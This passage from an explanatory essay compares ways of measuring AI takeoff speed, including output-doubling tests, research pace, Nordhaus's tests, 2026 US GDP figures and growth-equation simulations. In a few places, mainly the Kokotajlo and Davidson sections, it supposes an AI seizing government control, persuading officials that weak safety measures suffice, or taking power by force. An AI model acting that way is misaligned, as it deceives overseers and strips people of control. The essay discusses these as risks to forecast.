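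This acceleration could have happened without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share of the revenue does. For example, if the two start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold, their total grows 6.75-fold. Todd therefore thinks it matters whether Anthropic keeps growing this fast once it can no longer take customers from OpenAI.

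If AI output did keep growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach 48% of human output in Christiano's model before the first one-year doubling began. Takeoff would count as fast because total output would not yet have doubled, even though AI would already be producing almost $50 trillion in goods and services a year. Christiano thought that AI revenue in the tens of trillions would make a slow takeoff very likely. That conclusion follows only if the model also includes some of his corrections, such as complementarity.

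Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI output. It includes money that AI companies pay to suppliers of chips and electricity. It leaves out AI that a company uses internally and any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in the structure of the economy. In his model, the number of workers stays constant while capital, such as machines and software, becomes 10% more productive every year. Because capital can replace workers fairly easily, it gradually takes over production. Growth explodes after about 70 years, even though technology keeps improving at the same rate.

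The model predicts several changes along the way, which Nordhaus compared with historical data, mainly from the US. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of his published paper, summarises six tests:

| Expected change as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Productivity growth was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | The share was rising, but would take about a century |
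| Capital becomes very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling fairly slowly |
| The stock of capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking relative to output |
| Information technology makes up most capital | Its share was rising, but would take over a century |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Wage growth was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100. In his Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson stresses that four of the six predictions failed because the data pointed the opposite way.

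One respondent in the discussion accepted the results as some evidence against a singularity soon, but objected that they relied on a short stretch of data and a model with strong assumptions. A more basic problem with using these tests to rule out takeoff from AI is that they would probably miss a small sector that grows several-fold every year. In Christiano's model with threefold growth, AI output is only about 1% of human output four years before the first one-year doubling, far too little to move any of these indicators noticeably. The tests could still detect an acceleration that builds up over decades as capital replaces workers.

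### Years of technology per calendar year

Economic output combines haircuts, rent and rocket engines in one number. Cotra's measure covers only physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields from mid-2028. The measure is how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, the fields then make in each calendar year.

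On the fast view, AI improves itself within months to a level far beyond people, while physical technology hardly changes. The resulting AI needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until it has also automated the physical production of chips, power and everything else it runs on. Physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed up research modestly or merely stop it from slowing down.

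Measuring technological progress in years per calendar year makes it easy to calculate how much a lead in AI matters. If technology advances by two years per calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI gains a one-year lead in weapons. If it advances by 400 years per calendar year, the same country gains a 200-year lead.

Measuring it would take more work, because no statistical office publishes years of progress. For a single field, a forecaster could use a performance figure. Suppose the energy that a kilogram of battery can store has been rising by 5% a year. At that rate, ten years of progress is a 63% rise, so if storage rises by 63% in 2029, batteries have made ten years of progress in one. Combining fields is harder. If batteries advance by ten years and spacecraft by one, the average of 5.5 years describes neither. Some performance figures also have a physical ceiling, so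 progress on them must eventually stop however capable the AI becomes.

On the fast-takeoff view, physical technology takes off only after superintelligence arrives, so this test would give no warning of it. The test is more useful for defining what a forecaster means by takeoff than for detecting one early.

### When the decisive events come first

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Certain AI capabilities would bring about that point after some delay. The capabilities that would accelerate the economy, also after a delay, may be quite different. Unless both the capabilities and the delays match, the point of no return and the economic acceleration could be years apart, in either order.

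He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and replace millions of workers with cheaper AI. One very capable AI might be enough to take control of a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A dangerous AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that existing safety measures were good enough. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so it never shows up in sales.

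*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes two scenarios in which Christiano's test gives a misleading answer:

- Companies take years to deploy new technology. People see many profitable AI systems and plenty of warning signs, but output growth then goes from 3% to 300% a year without pausing at 30%. Takeoff counts as fast even though people had years to prepare.
- A government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy, and output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Takeoff counts as slow even though people had little time to respond.

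Kokotajlo also draws a parallel with 1700, when European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output appeared to be on its old trend. A commenter disputed this, arguing that growth was already unusual before 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. If the world's population had grown at even the lower rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied by about 4,000, but standard estimates are closer to a factor of 50. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported him less than he had thought.

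Christiano was not persuaded by the main argument either. He expected companies to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier products, quickly enough to speed up the economy before much better versions of the AI arrived. If he is right, the long deployment lag in the first scenario is unlikely.

Forecasters can avoid some of the problem by tracking the leading countries' economies instead of the world economy. If a country that produces a quarter of world output doubled its economy in a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world output would grow by only about 27%. Kokotajlo accepted that national output was a better measure and that AI companies' share prices were even better, but he thought his main objections still applied.

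He proposes instead calling takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, people are widely alarmed, many projects are at the frontier, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety than output is, but he acknowledges that they can't be looked up in a table of statistics. His objection is a good reason to prepare before growth speeds up, but less of a reason to stop forecasting growth, which still matters for jobs, incomes and the balance of power between countries.

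### How output can lag behind AI or miss it

New technologies spread slowly because organisations have to buy equipment, retrain staff and change how they work. These changes can reduce output at first. A constant delay would move the acceleration to a later date without making it sharper. But AI may speed up its own adoption. Suppose one AI technology is ready in 2028 and takes six years to spread, a second is ready in 2031 and takes three, and a third is ready in 2033 and takes one. Their effects all arrive in 2034, so fairly steady invention from 2028 to 2033 looks like a sudden jump in output.

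Essential tasks that AI can't do limit growth, just as work other than coding limits a laboratory's progress. If a strict bottleneck leaves a fifth of the work to people, output can rise at most fivefold, however capable AI becomes at everything else. That is enough for two doublings but not three. Economists call such limits Baumol effects. These effects would make output a poor measure of AI's ability but a fair measure of its effect on total production.

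Prices cause a different kind of trouble. To combine translations and houses in one total, statisticians weight them by price, and AI may change prices enormously. Suppose people spend 100 on translation and 900 on everything else. AI then makes translation 100 times cheaper, and people use 20 times as much of it, while everything else stays the same:

| Prices used to value output | Before | After | Growth |
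|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 1,000 | 2,900 | 190% |
| New prices | 901 | 920 | 2% |

Both answers are correct, because they use different prices for translation. Statistical offices such as the one in the US reduce the problem by continually updating the prices they use. If the price of translation fell steadily over several years, this method would give total growth of about 17%. A forecast about extreme growth should name the official series it will use, because the choice of method could decide the result.

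### The US economy in late 2026

US gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much output would grow in a year at the quarter's pace. Output rose about 1.1% during the quarter itself.

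This is above the average of 3.1% since 1947 (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). But growth was close to zero in the last quarter of 2025 and just over 2% in each of the next two quarters, so output grew by only about 2.2% over the year to September 2026. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports estimates of 2.9% for the current quarter. None of this looks like the start of an acceleration large enough to meet the takeoff tests.

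Early figures can also change a lot. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that BEA first put third-quarter growth at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% a month later. A bet that growth would exceed 4% would have lost if settled in October and won if settled in November. The second-quarter figure also rose, from 1.5% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) to 2.2% in the next release. Revisions of this size matter for a question about 4% growth, but hardly at all for one about 30%.

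AI accounts for part of the recent growth, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it. According to the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, with investment in computers and related equipment growing at 37.4% and software at 9.6% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). The net effect on GDP was smaller because companies imported much of the equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips, GDP rises by $40 million.

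These figures measure the cost of building AI, which is different from the AI output in Christiano's model. A data centre adds to GDP while it is under construction even if nobody ever uses it. AI output would appear as extra goods and services from the companies that use AI, and the investment figures don't measure those.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of more than 100. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, with people who consider world growth above 30% a year plausible. A modelling study by the research organisation RAND compares a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Growth in the second world is higher by 3.8 percentage points a year on average and by 2.6 points in the median simulation,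 so a minority of very high results pulls up the average. RAND treats this as an upper bound on the possible benefits because the study assumes that developers have made such AI safe and deployed it successfully.

Here is how quickly an economy that would otherwise grow by 3% a year would double under each view:

| View | Yearly growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 3.2% | Over 22 years |
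| RAND's average gain from fully autonomous AI | 6.8% | 10.5 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |

With RAND's average gain, growth would more than double but still fall far short of the 19% a year needed for output to double in four years. Christiano's test could not classify this future as fast or slow, because the test depends on a four-year doubling and a one-year doubling, and neither would occur.

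## Finding out why two measures disagree

If one forecaster calls takeoff fast and another calls it slow, it is tempting to average them and call it moderate. That makes sense only if both are estimating the same thing. In the following invented future nobody disputes what happens, yet the definitions still give different verdicts:

- In January 2027, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- In January 2028, AI matches people overall, though it is still worse than them at some tasks.
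- In late 2028, research pace reaches 10, so AI improves as much in about five weeks as it used to in a year.
- In January 2029, AI can do 100% of cognitive tasks and far exceeds people.
- World output grows by 3% in 2027, 4% in 2028, 8% in 2029, 25% in 2030, 60% in 2031 and 110% in 2032.

This is an intelligence explosion if judged by research pace. Bostrom's interval, from human level to superintelligence, lasts one year, which puts it in his moderate band. Davidson's, from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, lasts two years. Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output completes a four-year doubling before 2032, the first calendar year in which it doubles. It multiplies by 1.04 × 1.08 × 1.25 × 1.60, or about 2.25, from 2028 through 2031. If any twelve-month period counts and growth is even within each year, the first one-year doubling starts in October 2031, but output still grows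 about 2.1-fold in the four years before that.

Whether takeoff counts as slow depends on which doublings we compare. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it first doubled over two. Here output exactly doubles over 2030 and 2031, but it rises by only 34% in the eight years before that, assuming 3% growth up to 2027. Takeoff is therefore fast by this second comparison.

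Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) divides each doubling time by the next one. He calls takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less. If we count back from the end of 2032, the last three doublings in the invented future take about 20 years, 1.8 years and 11 months, so the ratios are about 11 and 2. The ratios between the world's five doublings since 1913 were all below 2. Davidson's best guess for takeoff was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, but he put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%.

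### The same AI in a slower economy

Now keep every date for AI's abilities and research pace, but let the rest of the economy take longer to put AI to use:

| | Early use | Late use |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, 2027 to 2032 | 3, 4, 8, 25, 60, 110% | 3, 3, 3, 5, 10, 110% |
| Research pace | Intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
| Bostrom's bands | Moderate (one year) | Moderate (one year) |
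| Davidson's interval | Two years | Two years |
| Output multiplies in 2028–2031 by | 2.25 | 1.23 |
| Christiano's test | Slow | Fast |

When AI reached the economy later, the result of the economic measure changed from slow to fast. At the end of 2031, output in the late-use future is only 26% higher than at the start of 2027, compared with 131% in the early-use future. "Fast" fairly describes the jump in economic growth from 10% to 110%, but it doesn't mean that AI improved more quickly or that its effects arrived sooner.

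Even two economic measures can rank these futures in opposite orders. Davidson also measures the time it takes growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. With early use, growth first reaches 5% in 2029 and 20% in 2030, one year apart. With late use, it reaches them in 2030 and 2032, two years apart. Late use therefore makes takeoff faster by Christiano's test and slower by Davidson's. But a small change in growth could remove the difference on Davidson's measure. If growth with late use were 4.9% in 2030 instead of 5%, the interval would start in 2031 and last one year, the same as with early use.

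### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly they go from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. For the economy, he takes "significant" to mean about $5 trillion of extra output a year and "transforming" something like a tenfold rise in the growth rate. Impact takeoff can differ between fields. For example, a shortage of equipment might hold back AI's effect on technology in general while the same AI gives an army a huge advantage.

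The measures apply to different stages of a chain of causes. A company first builds a more capable system, and benchmark scores, time horizons and milestone intervals are meant to measure that capability. The company then uses the system in its own research, which raises the pace of research and leads to still better systems. Other organisations adopt the technology, and eventually output changes.

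Research pace measures AI's impact on a single field, AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects impact in this field to follow capability fairly closely, because regulation is likely to be weaker there and companies have strong reasons to use their best AI on their own research.

In 2023, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%. He thought actual use would spread more slowly, taking about ten years to go from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided that developers can make AI do what they intend. Besides the usual delays, he expected workers and organisations to resist being replaced and people to be cautious about handing over decisions. Two people citing Davidson could therefore give different lengths for takeoff, three years if they measure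 what AI can do and ten if they measure how widely it is used.

Impact takeoff can also be faster than capability takeoff. A company might spend its computing power on improving its AI instead of selling access to it, then deploy everything at once when the improvements slow down. In Davidson's most extreme case, regulations keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with goals of its own takes power by force.

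### Six checks

Before treating a conflict between two measures as a dispute about the future, a forecaster can check for six other explanations:

| What may differ | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The units differ, or both sides use a word such as "speed-up" for different things | Convert one quantity into the other with a stated formula, or ask both forecasters the same question |
| Stage | One figure comes from inside a laboratory, the other from customers or national statistics | State the expected delay between the stages and allow for it |
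| Baseline period | Someone says "twice as fast" without saying as when | Recalculate both figures against the same earlier period |
| Set of models | One chart includes companies or unreleased models that the other leaves out | Redraw both trends with the same models |
| Scale | The verdict changes on a logarithmic axis, or one score has a ceiling | Use one scale for both, and check whether the conclusion holds on other reasonable scales |
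| Date | The data or the forecasts come from different months | Bring the older figure up to date, or compare both as of the older date |

It helps to correct for one difference between the measures at a time and note how much of the gap each correction removes. Anthropic's staff survey put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about 4x, while Todd estimated that AI was making overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The survey figure is a speed-up of labour, not of overall progress. Greenblatt's formula, from "Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research", converts a labour speed-up of 4 into a research pace of about 1.75. The remaining gap, between 1.75 and 1.2, is mostly a factual disagreement about how much AI helps the staff, because Todd's figure starts from a labour speed-up of about 1.6, which the same formula converts to 1.2.

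The share of research that AI does is yet another quantity. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace of progress. AI's share of the work could then rise from 20% to 60% without research speeding up.

#### Laboratory or economy

Sarma and colleagues divide AI's path into three stages: a capability comes into existence, organisations adopt it widely, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effects. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

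The delay between stages is uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Neither case is a reliable guide to the delay for more advanced AI, because user numbers can grow long before companies reorganise their work, and AI may speed up its own adoption. A forecaster who allows for a delay should therefore try several lengths.

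CSET notes that companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a score for the best public model may measure what a laboratory was using months ago.

#### Twice as fast as when?

*METR Time Horizons*, an online post, puts the doubling time of recent models' time horizons at about 3.5 months, compared with METR's original estimate of 7 months. If models keep up this rate, their pace will be twice the original trend but equal to the recent one. Two forecasters with the same data can therefore disagree about whether progress has sped up, because they compare it with different trends.

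A multiple is also more impressive when its baseline is faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR's later study of Anthropic used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so it already includes the faster progress that began in 2024. If progress on Anthropic's version of the index had doubled in speed in 2024, twice the baseline rate would be about four times the rate before the speedup.

#### Which models are on the chart

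A company that catches up with its rivals can improve much faster than the field as a whole. Suppose the best score in the world rises from 100 to 110 in a year, while one company's best score rises from 85 to 110. Someone who follows only that company sees a gain of 25 points rather than 10, and may see an acceleration even if the best score in the world is rising at its usual rate.

This may explain a real conflict over Mythos Preview. Todd noted that outside estimates put the model on trend on the ECI, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. His best guess was that Anthropic's index included more agentic coding and Epoch's more mathematics. A commenter replied that both charts used the same Anthropic scores. One converted them to Epoch's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, and the other compared it only with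 Anthropic's models. If the commenter is right, the conflict came mainly from the choice of models. A difference in scale may also have contributed a little. Todd had heard that Anthropic's scores were too high because it assigned the score of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than Epoch did.

Adding models from other companies also changes METR's estimate of the recent acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a pace of 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. The two estimates cover different groups of developers, so neither corrects the other.

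Including unreleased models can also change the result. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. He argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's internal models are on the chart.

#### Sudden on one scale, gradual on another

Sarma and colleagues cite research in which apparently sudden new abilities turned into smooth improvements when researchers replaced all-or-nothing scores with more finely graded ones. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has ten steps, each equally difficult, and an AI gets credit only if it completes all of them:

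| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

The left column rises by ten points from each row to the next, while the right column barely changes until the last two rows. A forecaster who wants to know when the AI becomes useful may care more about the right column, but its steep rise doesn't show that the AI's rate of improvement changed.

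#### Old forecasts in new publications

Forecasts can become outdated before they appear in print. The survey of AI academics that gave a median of 2047 took place in 2023 but did not appear in a journal until October 2025. The gap between its median and a market price from late 2025 would reflect both two years of changing beliefs and differences between the two groups. Individual forecasters also change their minds. Kokotajlo changed his date for an Automated Coder twice in eight months, so an old quotation may differ from his current forecast.

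### When the disagreement is about facts

If two forecasters answer the same precise question, at the same time and with the same information, and still give different probabilities, they disagree about the facts. In Davidson's 2023 estimates, changing a definition and changing a factual assumption had effects of similar size:

| What changes | Chance that takeoff takes under three years |
|---|---|
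| Nothing: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks across the economy | 50% |
| Definition: from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 30% |
| Fact: AGI needs about 10³¹ computing operations to train with 2020 algorithms, not 10³⁶ | 70% |

Davidson could give the answers 50% and 30% on the same day without contradicting himself. Someone who gives 70% because they think AGI is easier to train disagrees with him about the facts, and evidence about training could show who is closer to the truth.

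The two invented futures also leave open the factual question of how long organisations will take to adopt AI. Someone who expects early use and someone who expects late use disagree about this, even though they agree about everything AI can do and when. More benchmark scores would not help much to settle it, but data on how deeply companies use AI might.

People may still disagree widely after they adopt the same definitions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) similarly reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

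### Conflicts worth keeping

Even when the checks completely explain a conflict, a forecaster should report both figures. In the late-use future, AI has been far more capable than people for a full year by January 2030, yet world output is exactly where steady 3% growth would have put it. Averaging an intelligence explosion with unchanged economic growth would give a moderate takeoff, which happened neither in the laboratories nor in the economy.

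The forecaster could instead report the gap between when AI can do every cognitive task and when growth first exceeds 20% a year. The gap is one year with early use, ending in 2030, and three years with late use, ending in 2032. The longer gap gives employers and schools more time to adjust. But it also lets a large amount of unused capability build up, which companies could deploy suddenly or which could be dangerous even if it is never for sale. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity, though he called this estimate especially shaky.

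Sarma and colleagues note that some people find fast progress in laboratories combined with slow diffusion particularly worrying, because outsiders can see little of the progress until companies decide to deploy. They recommend basing safety and security policies on capabilities, while policies on jobs and education can follow the economic effects. A government in that situation would therefore need to measure both capabilities and economic effects. If it waited for an unusual change in economic output, its safety policies would come years late.

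The measures can also disagree in the opposite way, with economic growth accelerating while benchmark scores stay on trend. If organisations quickly adopt each modest improvement, the economy can change a great deal without any jump in capability. Someone who watched only the scores would miss that change.

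## Deriving every measure from one growth model

Reporting two measures side by side doesn't show how they fit together. If a forecaster gives a one in three chance that AI improves 100-fold within two years and a one in three chance of explosive economic growth within five, nobody can tell whether the two would happen in the same futures. A model of the process behind both can answer this. The forecaster simulates many futures and reads every definition of takeoff off each one:

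1. Write equations for how research improves AI, how better AI speeds up research, and how AI affects the economy.
2. Choose a range of plausible values for each unknown number, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If two numbers tend to be high together, draw them together.
3. Draw one value for each unknown and run the equations forward to get one future.
4. Record every measure in that future, including milestone dates, doubling times, research pace and the growth of output.
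5. Repeat with new draws, usually thousands of times.
6. Report how often each result occurs and how often results occur together.

### The growth equation

Most of these models are built around the growth equation mentioned earlier, d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is AI capability. Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate, *G* = *kA*^(*r* − 1). As AI improves, the growth rate falls if *r* is below 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and rises if *r* is above 1.

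How long the growth rate takes to rise tenfold follows in four steps:

1. When *A* grows by 1%, *G* grows by about (*r* − 1)%. Since *A* grows at rate *G*, *G* itself grows at rate (*r* − 1)*G*.
2. This means that 1/*G* falls by *r* − 1 every year. If *g* is the initial growth rate, then 1/*G* = 1/*g* − (*r* − 1)*t*.
3. *G* has risen tenfold when 1/*G* has fallen to 0.1/*g*, a drop of 0.9/*g*.
4. The time this takes is therefore *t* = 0.9/((*r* − 1)*g*).

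With *r* = 1.5 and *g* = 1.1 a year (a continuous rate, meaning that *A* initially triples each year), the answer is about 1.6 years. In the equation, *A* becomes infinite about two months later, at 1/((*r* − 1)*g*).

The exponent also determines how much AI has to improve before research pace reaches 10:

| Exponent *r* | Time until the growth rate is ten times higher | Growth in *A* by then |
|---|---|---|
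| 1.1 | 8.2 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 100-fold |
| 2 | 10 months | 10-fold |

An exponent just above 1 produces a tenfold pace only if AI can improve ten-billion-fold before it runs into some limit.

### Reading several measures off each future

In a small example of the whole procedure, *A* starts at 1 and initially triples each year, and the exponent is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. AI's output starts at 1% of human output and grows in proportion to *A*. In one version of the economy, AI's output adds to human output, as in Christiano's model, and in the other, bottlenecks limit AI's total contribution to 20%.

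| Exponent | Time for *A* to grow 100-fold | Research pace by then | End of first year with 30% output growth, no bottleneck | Same, with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 0.1 | Never | Never |
| 1 | 4.2 years | 1 | After 3.6 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years | 10 | After 1.5 years | Never |

Suppose a forecaster thinks the three exponents are equally likely and gives the bottleneck an even chance, whatever the exponent. The joint table is then:

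| | Output grows 30% in a year within five years | It does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* grows 100-fold within two years | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| It takes longer | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The two kinds of fast takeoff, quick AI improvement and explosive growth, each have a probability of one in three. They are related, because explosive growth has a 50% chance if AI improves quickly and a 25% chance if it doesn't. These conditional probabilities can't be worked out from the two overall probabilities alone.

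### Returns to research effort

The white paper on intelligence explosions from September 2026 uses the letter *r* for something else. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as the "returns to research effort", which is a ratio of two numbers in a standard model of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the amount of research labour, *δ* is a constant, *λ* is how strongly progress responds to more researchers, and *β* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The returns to research effort are *λ*/*β*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives *A* to the power 1 + *λ* − *β*, an exponent that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*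 calls *r*.

The two quantities are therefore related by:

exponent = 1 + *β* × (returns to research effort − 1)

The returns and the exponent are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1. They are equal if *β* is 1, but if *β* is 0.5, returns of 1.9 correspond to an exponent of only 1.45.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, which give an exponent of 1.39. If software improvements currently double efficiency in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress is ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, or 17 months.

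A *λ* of 1.40 is odd because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Models of this kind usually assume *λ* is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and the ratio *λ*/*β* stayed the same, the exponent would be 1.28 and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months, because the returns to research effort determine whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

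The estimates are also very uncertain. Only one of the three 90% intervals lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true returns could be higher.

The limited data also suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if computing power for experiments has to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether it has to.

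### How long each round of improvement takes

The equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r* leaves out growth that outpaces every exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord describes a possible case in which AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of how many there are. Then d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*, and the growth rate, *k* log *A*, doubles each time *A* is squared, for example from 100 to 10,000 and then to 100 million.

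Ord also examines what he calls the generation time, which is how long AI takes to produce an improvement that feeds back into the next round of research. If every round takes three months, only eight fit into two years, and AI can improve enormously in eight rounds but not infinitely. AI can improve infinitely by a finite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before it, so the rounds must shrink towards zero quickly enough. Halving their length each time is quick enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, so their total length grows without limit.

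The size of each improvement matters little to whether *A* reaches infinity in finite time. Adding the same amount to *A* each round is enough if the rounds shrink fast enough; otherwise, even improvements that grow extremely quickly won't get it there.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, but training runs can take three months or more, and the successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades. He considers it plausible that the growth rate in an explosion would rise as AI shortened the generations, level off when they could get no shorter, and fall as AI approached some ceiling. If generations shrank from a year to a week and each multiplied *A* by the same factor, research pace would rise to 52 times its starting level and stop there. Even at 10 times the starting level,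 each year would contain a decade of progress at the original pace.

Past growth alone can't show whether a curve will go to infinity, so Ord also wants forecasters to consider how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### When efficiency and capability are separate

In a model that measures progress with a single number *A*, many mediocre researchers can substitute for one brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces *A* with two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

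In his model, AI efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. With efficiency gains alone, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the speed at which people do the rest still limits progress. Capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether growth accelerates in the long run.

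Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by that of research staff, 0.86 a year. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in METR's suite. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend due to more computing power, he gets capability returns of 3.45.

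He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for six inputs:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 85% |
| Both above 1, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and come from the past. The simulations are more useful for showing which number to measure next. Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four published estimates behind his figure for efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put the efficiency returns between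 0.1 and 1.4.

Returns barely above 1 would also produce a very slow explosion. If *λ* is 1, efficiency returns of 1.07 correspond to an exponent of about 1.065. With efficiency growing at 0.92 a year, research would take about 15 years to become ten times faster. This would count as an explosion under Tadepalli's definition, but few people would call it a fast takeoff.

His model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also never reaches full automation. It treats AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, so it could miss an explosion driven by that judgement.

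### From research to capability to output

Three larger models connect these steps in different ways:

| | Davidson's compute-centric model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines capability | Effective compute, relative to what full automation requires | Same | Effective compute, linked to METR's time horizons |
| How AI speeds up AI research | AI takes over research tasks | AI raises output, which pays for more research | AI writes code and chooses better experiments |
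| Economic output | Included | Included | Not included |

Davidson starts from the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks. His best guess was that this is 10,000 times the amount needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. AI crosses this gap in four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or in two years if it grows 100-fold a year. As AI crosses the gap, it takes over part of the research on software and chips, and in his simulations this shortened the interval by a factor of about 2.5.

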